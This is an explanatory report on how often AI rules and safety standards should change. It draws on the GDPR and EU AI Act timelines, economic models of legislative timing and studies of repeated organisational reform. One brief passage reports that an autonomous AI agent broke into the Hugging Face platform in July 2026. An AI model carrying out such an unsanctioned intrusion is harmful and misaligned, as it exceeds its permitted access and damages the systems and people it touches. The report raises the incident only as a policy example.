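# Pacing successive changes to AI regulation and safety standards

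## What it takes for a rule to take effect

Legislatures pass statutes on artificial intelligence (AI), regulators issue guidance, and standards bodies write technical specifications. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A rule change is any change, binding or voluntary, in what these texts require of an organisation. These changes come quickly. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and by August 2026 had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems before they had ever applied. High-risk systems are AI systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or built into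 regulated products.

Each rule change takes work and time to put into effect. Companies have to find out what the new text means for them, rewrite procedures, train staff and start keeping different records. Regulators have to hire people and learn what to check. If a second change comes before this work is finished, some of the work may be wasted, and organisations may learn to wait instead of preparing. If the second change comes too late, people keep following a rule that no longer fits. Pacing means deciding how far apart rule changes should come, in what order, and when legislators should repair a rule instead of replacing it.

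### The stages of a rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data, has been through every stage from adoption to visible effect. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, have so far reached first enforcement. The GDPR dates in the table come from *GDPR at 10*, Pliauškaitė's chronology for the IAPP, the privacy profession's association. The early AI Act dates come from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

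| Stage | Who does the work | GDPR | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Legislature | 27 April 2016 | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | Nobody; the date follows from the text | 24 May 2016 | 1 August 2024 |
| Guidance and standards | Regulators, standards bodies | Guidelines before and after May 2018 | Template for training-data summaries, 24 July 2025 |
| Application date | Companies must now obey | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2025 |
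| Compliance work | Companies, advisers, auditors | Rush in May 2018 | Informal talks with the regulator, 2025–26 |
| First enforcement | Regulators | 2018 | August 2026 |
| Visible effect | Users and customers notice | Still growing 7 to 9 months after application | Too early to tell |

A rule becomes law when it enters into force, but few or none of its duties may start then. Companies must comply from the application date. EU legislators put two years between entry into force and application for the GDPR. For general-purpose AI models, they allowed one year, and then a second year before the Commission could fine anyone. They also gave companies with models already on the market until August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data. This is a temporary form of grandfathering, which means exempting existing products or firms from a new rule.

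Legislators rarely write enough detail for a company to act on, so other bodies fill it in. For the GDPR this was the Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of national data protection authorities, which explained, for example, when a firm must appoint a data protection officer. For many products and for high-risk AI, European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the matching legal requirement. This work can run very late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission consulted on general-purpose models from July to September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. Companies nominally had a year to prepare, but the Commission published the template for training-data summaries only nine days before the duty to publish one applied.

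The next step is absorption, in which organisations turn a new rule into working procedures, staff skills and records. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) tracked part of this process for the GDPR. The study scanned the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in total, roughly once a month from January to October 2018, and recovered older privacy policies from the Internet Archive. Half of the sites updated their policies in the month before the law began to apply in May 2018. More than 60% had made no changes in 2016 or 2017, and about 15% had still made none since the law's adoption. The share of sites showing a cookie notice rose from 46% in January to 62% at the end of May, then by only about one more point between June and November.

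The changes the scans detected were mostly changes to text. The average privacy policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, while sites used about as many third-party tracking services as before. Only 37 sites began asking for explicit consent before tracking anyone. This does not show that the two years of notice were mostly wasted, because a privacy policy is written at the end of a compliance project and the scans could not detect the internal work behind it.

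Companies that build general-purpose AI models had different tasks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, expected them by August 2026 to have checked whether their models met the legal criteria, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed a voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Outside assessors also have work to do. Those that EU law calls notified bodies certify some high-risk systems before sale, and the AI Office has already asked leading developers about independent evaluations of their models.

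Regulators also need time to adjust to a new rule. In the GDPR's first months, companies afraid of heavy fines reported trivial matters, and the UK's data protection authority received around 500 inquiries a week. Austria imposed the first fine, 4,800 euros plus costs, on the owner of a betting shop whose camera filmed the pavement. Cross-border cases better show how long authorities took to reach a normal pace of work. Under the one-stop-shop procedure, a single lead authority handles a company that operates in several countries. Pliauškaitė reports 2 final decisions under this procedure in 2018, 79 in 2019, 141 in 2021 and 572 in 2025, so the yearly number was still rising seven years after the GDPR began to apply. Fines are a worse guide because a few huge ones dominate the totals. Ireland alone accounted for about 1.55 billion of the nearly 2 billion euros that authorities imposed in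 2023.

The AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office, which handles general-purpose models, and national authorities, which handle most other systems. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler or 29 August according to the legal news site Mondaq. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the recipients had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the informal talks. The duty to publish a summary was a year old by then, though some of these companies may have been relying on the later date for older models. National governments were slower. They had until August 2025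 to name a single contact point for enforcement, but only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 (2026) covered for the Chinese business news service Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The last stage is a change in practice that outsiders can see. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), the estimated median loss in a website's weekly visits was 3.5% three months after the GDPR began to apply and 5.5% after six months, and the effect kept growing through months seven to nine. Reducing web traffic was not a goal of the GDPR, so these figures show when a side effect appeared, not whether the law succeeded. The meaning of the rule also took time to settle. The EU's Court of Justice ruled only in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to cookies.

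The absorption lag, the time between a rule's adoption and when it changes practice, can vary within a single law. Under the GDPR, it was about two years for privacy notices, but the law had not yet changed how websites tracked visitors by June 2018, when Degeling and colleagues made their comparison.

### Law that lags and law that outruns its users

Most writing about technology and law is about how law lags behind technology. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) defines this pacing problem as a mismatch between the speed of innovation and the capacity of regulatory systems to respond. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* (Karanai Margan) explains that regulators sometimes delay deliberately, because early rules can stifle a technology and good evidence about its risks appears only once many people use it. The drawback of waiting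 is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge: a technology is easy to control while its effects are unknown, but hard to control by the time they are known.

Lateness causes misfit, a gap between what a rule assumes and how the technology or market now works. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot repurposed for mental health advice. The software may be identical, but a rule that classified it by its original use now has it in the wrong category.

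AI moves fast enough that a law can stop fitting it before the law takes full effect. In late July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). EU legislators had finished the AI Act two years earlier, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for such models until a few days after the break-in.

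Rule changes can also come faster than companies, regulators and standards bodies can carry them out, a problem that would exist even if the technology stood still. The typical sign is overlap, where legislators or regulators adopt a new change before the previous one has taken effect. If a change takes two years to absorb, an organisation facing one change a year is always working on two at once, and one facing a change every six months is working on four. If compliance staff does not grow, each change then takes longer than two years and the number in progress rises.

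People confuse the two problems because in both, practice doesn't match the rules. The pacing problem arises when practice moves ahead of the rules, and the other arises when rules change faster than organisations can absorb them. Telling them apart matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Currie and colleagues want regulators to detect and respond to new AI behaviour in near real time, which would reduce misfit but add rule changes that somebody has to absorb. A freeze on rule changes gives companies time to catch up but lets misfit grow.

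A freeze isn't a safe way to avoid overload either. Currie and colleagues warn that a long delay can end in public backlash and overcorrection, which would mean a large, rushed change. To show how quickly pressure can build, they describe how Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT within months of its release in late 2022, and how the EU later sped up its negotiations on the AI Act to deal with the models behind such tools. In the summer of 2026, the AI Act faced both overload and pressure to change. Dozens of companies had not produced a document due under the existing rules, while the Hugging Face intrusion had people asking whether those rules were already out of date.

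### Stability, repair and replacement

The complaint that rules change too often is much older than AI. In *The Federalist 62*, a February 1788 newspaper essay supporting a United States Senate, Madison condemned "continual change even of good measures". He argued that nobody can follow laws that are "repealed or revised before they are promulgated", that no prudent merchant will invest in a plan that may become illegal before it can be carried out, and that the profit from each new regulation goes to the few who can watch for it. In the twentieth century, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* that a ruler who changes the rules too often for people to guide their conduct by them has failed to make law, and that nobody has a moral duty to obey a rule that "changed every minute". *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), from a Pomona College philosophy course, objects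 that a state can have laws which nobody is morally obliged to obey, but grants that the rule of law depends on conditions like Fuller's. These arguments establish that rules can change too often, but they don't help decide whether two years is too often.

The kind of change matters as well as the interval between changes. Maintenance means small, regular corrections that keep a rule's basic structure. In 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed simpler record-keeping under the GDPR for small and medium-sized companies. Eligible firms would keep fewer records but answer to the same authority under the same law.

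An overhaul replaces a rule's basic structure, categories or institutions. The GDPR, for example, replaced national data protection laws with one directly applicable regulation. Those laws were based on a 1995 directive and differed widely between member states.

Maintenance should be easier to absorb because it leaves earlier work usable. Mondaq advises companies facing questions from the AI Office to start from the procedures they built for data protection inspections, which they can do only while the underlying structure stays recognisable. But small corrections can go on for years without fixing a category that was wrong from the start, and they also accumulate. Madison also criticized amending laws, calling those that filled the American statute books "monuments of deficient wisdom".

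Several kinds of evidence can help in weighing these considerations. Formal models derive the best time to act from assumptions about the harm from misfit and the disruption from change. They show which quantities matter but don't measure them. Statistical studies follow many organisations through repeated reform and can show whether performance drops as changes accumulate. But governments tend to reform organisations that are already doing badly, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Case histories from schools, hospitals, nuclear plants and other regulated industries show how overload happens, but people write up the memorable cases.

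The record of AI laws and safety frameworks up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence but also the thinnest, because hardly any AI rule has been through all its stages yet. Comparing the calendars of different jurisdictions shows that a company can face overlapping changes even when each legislature spaces its own changes sensibly.

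## Formal models of when to change a rule

Formal work on the timing of laws borrows mostly from the economics of investment. A company that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand collapses, so it may do better to wait until it knows more, even if the factory looks profitable today. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) turned this into a formula. The usual rule, to invest whenever benefits exceed costs, leaves out the value of being able to decide later. In simulations with fairly ordinary numbers, it was sometimes best to wait until benefits were about twice the cost.

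### The value of waiting

In 2004 Parisi and colleagues applied this reasoning to legislation. A law takes time and money to make, and legislators can't recover either if the law turns out badly. They don't know in advance how well it will work, and they can usually postpone passing it.

*The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) gives a two-period example in which postponing a decision can be better than acting now. The example concerns whether to develop a plot of land, but the reasoning also applies to a rule that cannot be fully undone. Suppose the rule brings benefits of 1 in the first period and 4 afterwards, but has a 30% chance of destroying something worth 10, such as a useful line of products. Nobody will know whether it is harmful until the second period. A legislature that must decide now expects benefits of 5 and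 a loss of 3, so it passes the rule and gains 2 on average. A legislature that can wait gives up the first period's benefit but passes the rule only if it turns out to be harmless. This gives it a 70% chance of gaining 4, or 2.8 on average, so waiting is better even though passing the rule immediately would also be worthwhile.

In general, if the first-period benefit is τ, the later benefit η and the possible loss ω, the legislature should act at once only when the probability of the loss is at most τ/(ω − η), which is one in six in this example. If it had to decide now or never, it should act at any probability up to (τ + η)/ω, which is one in two. Between those two probabilities, the legislature should wait even though the rule has a positive expected value.

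In *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, Fagan and Khan list four conditions that favour delay in the model by Parisi and colleagues: legislators can't recover the cost of lawmaking, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and its short-term benefits are small. Reversing any of these shortens the wait. If the first-period benefit in the example were 3 instead of 1, acting at once would be worth 4 and waiting would still be worth 2.8. If the second period brought no new information, the legislature would lose a period's benefits by waiting and gain nothing.

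Parisi and colleagues extended their model to cover cases where legislators can learn how a law works only by passing it. The more they learn from an early law, the less they gain by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, adds a middle option. A company can deploy at once and sink the full cost, wait and learn nothing about its own organisation, or pay a smaller sum for a pilot and decide about the rest afterwards. The pilot is worth the money only because it changes what the company can do later.

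A legislature can run something like a pilot by trying a rule on a few firms or starting with a voluntary code, but it learns little from any rule until companies have adapted to it. Legislators could not have learned much about whether the GDPR could work from its first month, for example. A legislature that revises a rule that early loses most of the information that justified adopting it early.

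Parisi and colleagues also allowed for politicians' own preferences about timing. *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver, 2026) models one source of these preferences, an upcoming election. A politician has two periods before the vote, and voters can see whether and when a policy came into force but can't judge its quality unless it visibly succeeds. A policy that starts early has more time to succeed before the vote, even if more preparation would have improved it.

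Fagan and Khan give a different reason for moving early. In their model, a crisis may strike at a random time, and lawmakers announce the date on which a preventive rule will take effect. The public then decides how much to prepare, and its preparation makes the rule more effective. People prepare less for a later date because the crisis is more likely to come first. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if preparation were fixed. This is an argument against distant application dates, but the model assumes that lawmakers and the public have the same goal. Companies facing compliance costs may not share that goal, and Fagan and Khan set such cases aside.

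Postponement also creates a backlog. Heyes and Kapur extend their example to a planner who can carry out only one project at a time while a new proposal arrives every period. A postponed project may never get its turn, or it may displace a better one. Deciding early therefore carries a bonus, which they call "keeping the desk clear". The bonus grows with the expected importance of future proposals and shrinks if planners expect those proposals to gain from waiting too. They cite research on World Bank projects between 1970 and 2017, which found that limited capacity significantly hindered success when many projects ran at once. Regulators and compliance departments also have limited capacity, and a legislature that postpones several rules may deliver them all at once.

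Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses the investment argument against hurried AI bills. Regulators who wait keep a "real option", the right but not the obligation to act later with better information. Rinehart argues that the United States has rules in the meantime, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on AI, along with consumer protection law and the courts. Rinehart concedes that waiting leaves companies uncertain, which is why some of them ask for legislation. The argument is sound if the four conditions hold, but Rinehart doesn't estimate any of them, and people who disagree about AI bills mostly disagree about one of them, the size of the short-term benefits.

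### Precise rules and vague ones

Lawmakers also choose how precisely to write a law. A precise rule might require an audit of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, while a vague one might require developers to take reasonable care. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treat vagueness as a form of flexibility. The precise rule gives more guidance, but a change in training methods can make it obsolete, so its drafters gain more by waiting for information. The vague rule covers more possible futures, so its drafters can act sooner. According to the 2009 version, the less precise a law for a fast-moving field is, the shorter the delay should be.

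This suggests that AI rules should set general duties first and technical detail later. But with the AI Act's training-data summaries, legislators settled the broad duty early and left the Commission to decide when to set the details, and it published its template only shortly before the duty took effect. If companies can't start most of the work until they have the details, a vague law passed early may not change practice any sooner than a precise law passed late.

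### Policy decay

The investment models mostly consider one law, made once. Molk and Rowell (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, object to treating regulation as an on/off switch, because earlier decisions have lasting effects on later ones. The most developed model of successive changes is by two political economists, Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*. They start with misfit, which they call decay. In their model, every policy works less well as the world changes, which makes everyone worse off.

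Two players bargain over a policy. The Proposer, for example the leadership of Congress, makes an offer that the Voter, for example the President, can only accept or refuse. They disagree about the policy's direction, but both want it to work. Suppose the Voter's ideal position is 0, the Proposer's is 2, and the policy starts at 0 with full quality. The Voter's loss is the square of the policy's distance from 0 plus any quality lost, and quality falls by 1 a year. After a year without legislation, the Voter's loss would be 1. The Proposer can offer to restore full quality and move the policy to position 1, where the Voter's loss is also 1, and the Voter accepts. If the Proposer makes such an offer every year, the policy is at √t after t years and reaches the Proposer's ideal after four. From then on, legislation only restores lost quality.

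This contradicts the standard theory of gridlock, in which a policy between the two ideal points cannot change. In the model, the prospect of decay is enough to keep legislation passing, and neither side ever experiences the decay. Until the policy reaches the Proposer's ideal, every repair also comes with a concession on substance. A company watching AI legislation should expect a bill that fixes an outdated definition to make substantive changes too.

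The result depends on both sides being hurt when a rule stops fitting the world. Callander and Martin contrast this decay with drift, where change in the world helps one side at the other's expense. For example, inflation erodes a minimum wage fixed in dollars. Employers may welcome this, so the two sides can't agree to restore it. Traffic law decayed when cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century and killed thousands of children, and everybody agreed that it had to change. An AI rule can decay or drift. If the definition of a covered model stops covering some firms, those firms have no reason to support fixing it.

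Because continuous legislation is unrealistic, Callander and Martin add frictions that let decay build up. If each proposal places a burden on the Proposer, legislation comes at intervals, which are longer when the burden is greater. Waiting also helps the Proposer, because a Voter suffering from a badly outdated policy will concede more.

Unequal information is another friction. Officials who carry out a policy usually notice problems before legislators do, so in the model the Voter, who stands for the executive branch, sees each period's decay first. The Proposer has to guess how large a concession to demand. When the decay is small, the Voter refuses and the problem remains. The model predicts that a sudden crisis gets a quick response, while slow decay accumulates until somebody has to act.

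Politicians might avoid all this by letting agencies repair rules themselves, or by writing rules that adjust automatically, as US Social Security payments do for inflation. Callander and Martin think automatic adjustment has limited use, because few kinds of decay are as easy to measure as prices. Letting agencies repair rules would work better, but it would take away the Proposer's leverage. They suggest this is one reason legislatures burden agencies with procedural requirements. Legislatures may therefore be deliberately blocking the fastest way to maintain AI rules.

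The same player always makes the proposals in the first model, but *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2024) lets power change hands whenever a policy stays unrepaired, so the opposition can gain office by blocking repairs. The governing side usually has to make concessions to get a repair through when decay is small, but it extracts concessions from the opposition when decay is large. Policy moves back and forth and never settles.

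In 1,000 simulated histories of 1,000 periods each, the players' average loss was about 0.30 per period, compared with 0.25 under a permanent compromise with no decay. When decay was 50% larger on average, the loss rose to about 0.33. Both sides would prefer the compromise, but neither can commit to keeping it.

These figures leave out the problem of pacing because changing a policy in the model is free and immediate. Callander and Martin assumed this so that any decay left in the model would come from politics. If companies had to retrain staff after each change, the constant back and forth would be more wasteful than the simulation shows.

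### A worked example of intervals, overlap and repair

If changing a rule cost nothing, a government would revise it with every piece of news. Because each change has a cost, the government waits between changes, and simple arithmetic shows how long it should wait. The example that follows is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a rule fits perfectly on the day of its adoption, and its misfit then costs *a* per year for each year of its age. Each change costs *K*, absorption takes *L* years, and changes come every *T* years. A rule starts to affect practice at age *L* and stays in use until the next one replaces it at age *L* + *T*, so its average age while in use is *L* + *T*/2. The yearly cost is then:

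*aL* + *aT*/2 + *K*/*T*

Longer gaps raise the second term and lower the third. The total is smallest where the two are equal, at *T* = √(2*K*/*a*). Warehouse managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. The table shows cases with a lag of two years.

| Misfit cost (*a*) | Cost of a change (*K*) | Years between changes (*T*) | Cost of the lag | Cost of ageing between changes | Cost of changing | Total per year |
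|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 52 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| 16 | 40 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 80 |

When misfit grows four times as fast, the best interval halves. Getting the interval wrong by a factor of two does only moderate damage. With *a* = 1, changing the rule every two or eight years, instead of every four, raises the annual cost from 6 to 7.

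When *a* reaches 16, the formula gives an interval of one year. That is shorter than the two-year lag, so each change overlaps with the one before. If overlap does no harm, yearly changes still cost less, at 48 against 52 for a two-year cycle. But if overlap raises the cost of each change from 8 to 40, because staff are working on two versions at once and discarding part of the first, yearly changes cost 80 and the two-year cycle is better. The two-year cycle beats every shorter one once overlap pushes the cost of a change above 12.5. Studies of repeated reform and the history of nuclear safety rules can help to show how much overlap adds.

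The lag *L* doesn't appear in the formula for the best interval, but it can account for the largest part of the annual total. Each year cut from the lag lowers that total by *a*. With *a* = 16, shortening absorption from two years to one lowers it by 16, while moving from a two-year interval to the best one lowers it by only 4. A one-year lag also allows yearly changes without overlap, which brings the total to 32. Publishing guidance and templates earlier would therefore help more than fine-tuning the legislative calendar, at least in fields where rules age quickly.

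The best schedule also changes when small repairs are possible. Suppose *a* = 1 again, and repairs costing 0.375 each can fix three quarters of the misfit, while the remaining quarter needs an overhaul costing 8. The formula now gives a repair every year and an overhaul every eight years, half as often as without repairs. Together they cost 2.75 a year plus the lag, compared with 4 plus the lag for overhauls alone.

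The saving depends on companies absorbing repairs quickly. If each repair took two years to absorb, as an overhaul does, yearly repairs would always overlap. If companies can absorb a repair in one year, the cost of the lag falls from 2 to 1.25 and the total from 4.75 to 4. Even then, some repairs would arrive while companies were still absorbing an overhaul.

### What the models leave out

The waiting models assume that information arrives by itself, but in practice interested parties supply much of it. *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (2022) models lobbyists who want legislators to delay a vote until more is known. To persuade impatient legislators, the lobbyists have to promise sufficiently precise information later. When the drawbacks of waiting become too great, they switch from private to public lobbying. The length of a delay may therefore depend on who can promise useful evidence,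 and firms that benefit from an outdated rule have a reason to promise it.

The worked example also assumes that misfit grows steadily, but some hazards arrive suddenly, like the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Expected values can account for part of this risk. If each extra year of a rule's age adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster with a loss of 300, that adds 3 to *a*. If *a* starts at 1, the best interval falls from four years to two. But nobody knows the real probability or the size of the loss, so *T* is only as reliable as the guesses for them.

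*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the hazard directly as a chance of catastrophe that AI development raises and safety research lowers. Both use the same computing power, and nobody knows in advance how productive the safety research will be. If the research goes slowly, a ceiling on risk pushes back the date, while a deadline keeps the date and allows more risk. Legislators face a similar choice between a fixed application date and a readiness trigger, a clause that starts an obligation only when a stated condition is met, such as the publication of standards.

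Irreversible harms cause the most trouble for the waiting argument, because it can support either holding off on regulation or holding back the technology. Rinehart applies it to regulation, since legislators may regret a rule. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies it to the technology. In its model, a firm can't scale a technology back down after expanding it, and may not bear all the harm it causes. People learn about the dangers both by expanding the technology and by letting time pass. The best policy in the worst case is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Slower growth also leaves time to develop safeguards and legal rules.

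Which of them is right about a particular rule depends on whether the rule or the technology would be harder to reverse. Heyes and Kapur note that money spent on compliance is also irreversible, which favours a less strict policy. According to a summary of research by Bocconi University, firms may deliberately make their actions harder to reverse, for instance by integrating their platforms quickly after a merger, and this strengthens the case for acting first. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap is the closest of these proposals to regular maintenance, since its level changes while its form stays the same. But their regulator can adjust it every period for free, and would have to do so less often if each adjustment had a cost like *K*.

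## Statistical studies of repeated reform and growing rulebooks

In the worked example, a two-year cycle is better than a yearly one only if overlap between changes makes each one much more expensive. Researchers have looked for that extra cost mainly in government agencies, because governments reorganise them often and keep records of the changes. For instance, the Flemish chancellery department had already been through two mergers in four years when the Flemish government planned a third, according to Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues (2021), in *De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties*.

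Most of the statistical work comes from one research group at the University of Antwerp. Its members call the damage from too many reforms in a row "repetitive change injury", after the strain injuries people get from repeating a movement. If such injuries exist, the harm a change does depends on how many others came shortly before it.

### The reform index

Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More reforms, less innovation?*, studied 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They took each body's history of structural reforms, such as transfers of units or tasks, from a database. The outcome was innovation culture, which they measured with a 2013 survey. Each body's top management rated, from 0 to 6, how well four terms described the body: innovation, risk taking, willingness to experiment and creativity. The researchers added the four ratings and divided by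 24 to get a score between 0 and 1.

To turn a history into a number, they gave every reform a strength. Absorbing units or tasks from another organisation, or losing some to one, counted as 3. A new legal status or an entirely new task counted as 2, and a new name or a move to another ministry counted as 1. They divided the strength by the number of years since the reform, squared the result and added up all the reforms in the body's history:

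Σ (strength ÷ years since the reform)²

| Major reforms (strength 3) before the survey | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One, ten years ago | (3/10)² | 0.09 |
| One, a year ago | (3/1)² | 9 |
| Two, one and three years ago | (3/1)² + (3/3)² | 10 |
| Two, one and nine years ago | (3/1)² + (3/9)² | 9.1 |

Finally, they divided each body's score by the average score, on the theory that organisations compare their own upheaval with that of others in the same government.

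Bodies with more turbulent histories had less innovative cultures. The coefficient was -0.0138, so a body one standard deviation (2.85) higher on the index scored about 0.04 lower on the culture scale. That is about one point out of the original 24, the same as a manager rating creativity 4 instead of 5. The result is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, so if there were no real link, chance would still produce one this strong in up to one sample in ten.

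Managers may exaggerate how innovative their organisations are. Wynen and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of organisations that reported an innovative culture but made little use of techniques such as quality standards and customer surveys. With the adjusted scores, the coefficient was -0.0151, again significant only at the 10% level.

A bigger problem is that the index mostly measures how recently the last major reform happened and barely registers the gap between reforms. In the table, a single major reform one year ago gives a score of 9. Adding an earlier major reform raises the score to 10 if it came three years ago and to 9.1 if it came nine years ago.

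The index is also lopsided. The average body scored 1.1 and the highest scored 16.3. The published averages imply that the highest-scoring body accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in the index, so its managers' opinions strongly influence the result. Wynen and colleagues report similar findings from a simple count of reforms, which is some reassurance that one unusual organisation didn't produce the effect. But a count ignores timing, so neither version can show whether two years between reforms is better than one.

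### Absence, silence and initiative

The group then studied absenteeism, a measure that doesn't depend on managers' opinions. *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019) compares absenteeism with reform histories. *Repetitive reform*, a summary of the group's work by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, explains that the study followed 34 Flemish bodies between 2012 and 2016. Intense sequences of reform raised absenteeism disproportionately, so a reform seems to do more harm when it comes on top of others. Of the Antwerp studies, this one comes closest to the assumption that made yearly changes a bad idea in the worked example, although it measured absence and not the cost of putting a reform into practice.

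Other researchers have also linked reorganisation to absence. *Reorganization increases long-term sickness absence at all levels of hospital staff* (2014) reports this result from panel data on employees of Norwegian public hospitals. This is evidence that reorganisation itself increases absence, but not that a series of reorganisations has a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

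In *Just keep silent…Defensive silence as a reaction to successive structural reforms*, Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues (2020) studied whether repeated reforms lead to defensive silence, which means keeping quiet about a problem for fear of the consequences. They combined staff surveys from 2006 and 2016 with a database of reforms, covering 1,077 employees in 41 Norwegian state agencies. The surveys asked how often in the past year people had failed to raise a matter because they expected a dispute, and how often they had put aside a proposal or draft regulation because it was controversial. Answers ran from 1 (very often) to 5 (never) and averaged 3.9.

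Each additional reform in an agency's history lowered the score by 0.04 points on a scale of about one to five. *Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, incorrectly describes this as a 4% increase in silence. A difference of three reforms, roughly one standard deviation, lowered the score by 0.12 points. The effect could hardly have been large, because only about 7% of the variation in silence was between agencies and survey years, and the rest was between individuals.

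Kleizen counted reforms in three ways. The simple lifetime total gave the clearest result, significant at the 1% level. A count in which older reforms gradually lost weight was significant at 5%, and one in which they lost weight very quickly was significant only at 10%. If the harm came mainly from the shock of a recent reform, one would expect the reverse. Either agencies take a long time to recover from reforms, or the agencies that governments reform most often differ from the rest in some lasting way unrelated to the reforms.

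Recovery time matters a great deal for pacing, and Kleizen relies on earlier studies for it. One followed employees after a downsizing and found that most measures, such as commitment and feelings of job security, had partly recovered after sixteen months. Another found a partial recovery a year after an organisation's repeated changes ended. Downsizing is harder on people than a new reporting duty, so a year or more is probably a high estimate for most rule changes.

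The group also used a staff survey from the Australian public service. Wynen and colleagues recount that employees who reported several organisational changes also reported less support from their managers for trying new ideas. In Flanders, heads of public bodies with longer reform histories felt they had less freedom to set their own strategy. That result comes from the same survey of 45 managers as the study of innovation culture, so the two are not independent tests. Kleizen warns that repeated restructuring may make public bodies, including supposedly independent supervisory agencies, pay more attention to signals from politicians.

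*Does organizational change trigger civil servant proactivity?* (Verlinden, Bach and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful study for questions of pacing because it compares how people with different histories react to new changes. It surveyed 710 employees of a Belgian health and welfare agency in 2021 and again eleven months later, and tracked how each person's answers changed. The questions about initiative included suggesting better ways to do a task and raising issues that might cause a dispute.

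On average, people who noticed more change between the surveys showed more initiative, with a coefficient of 0.121. The effect was weaker for those who had already been through more change. The coefficient was 0.223 among people who had reported relatively little change in the first survey. Among those who had reported a great deal, it was 0.066, too small to distinguish from zero, so new changes neither reduced nor clearly increased their initiative. The same reform may therefore get a good response from one organisation and none from another. A legislature that judges a rule by how the first companies took it up may be too optimistic about companies still dealing with three earlier rules.

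### Threat-rigidity

The Antwerp researchers explain most of their findings by threat-rigidity, a theory proposed in 1981 by the organisational psychologists Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, who argued that organisations become less flexible when their members feel threatened. Even a good reform can be threatening, because people don't know whether they will keep their job, their boss or the projects they care about.

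The process begins when stress leads employees to fall back on familiar routines and avoid attracting attention. Managers feel that they have to act quickly, so they make decisions in a small group and impose stricter procedures to prevent mistakes. They also have too much information to deal with, so they rely on solutions that worked in the past. Employees then have less say, which gives them even less reason to speak up. These effects wear off after a single reform, but if another comes too soon, people see no end to the upheaval, and their temporary caution can become part of the organisation's culture. The theory therefore predicts that too much reform will make agencies less adaptable, even though governments often reform them to make them more adaptable.

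The same thing could happen in a company's compliance department. Staff who have seen two versions of a rule in two years might refer every question to their managers, follow the most literal reading of the rule and say nothing when a procedure doesn't work. The company would comply on paper, and the regulator would hear about the problems late. The Antwerp studies don't test this, because they cover only public bodies.

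Even for agencies, the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Wynen and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer centralisation because their 2017 data didn't measure it. A later doctoral thesis from the same group, Verlinden's *Does repeated change paradoxically undermine organizational adaptability?* (2024), provides more direct evidence. In it, civil servants who had experienced more changes were less clear about their role, had less autonomy and behaved less proactively, roughly as the theory predicts.

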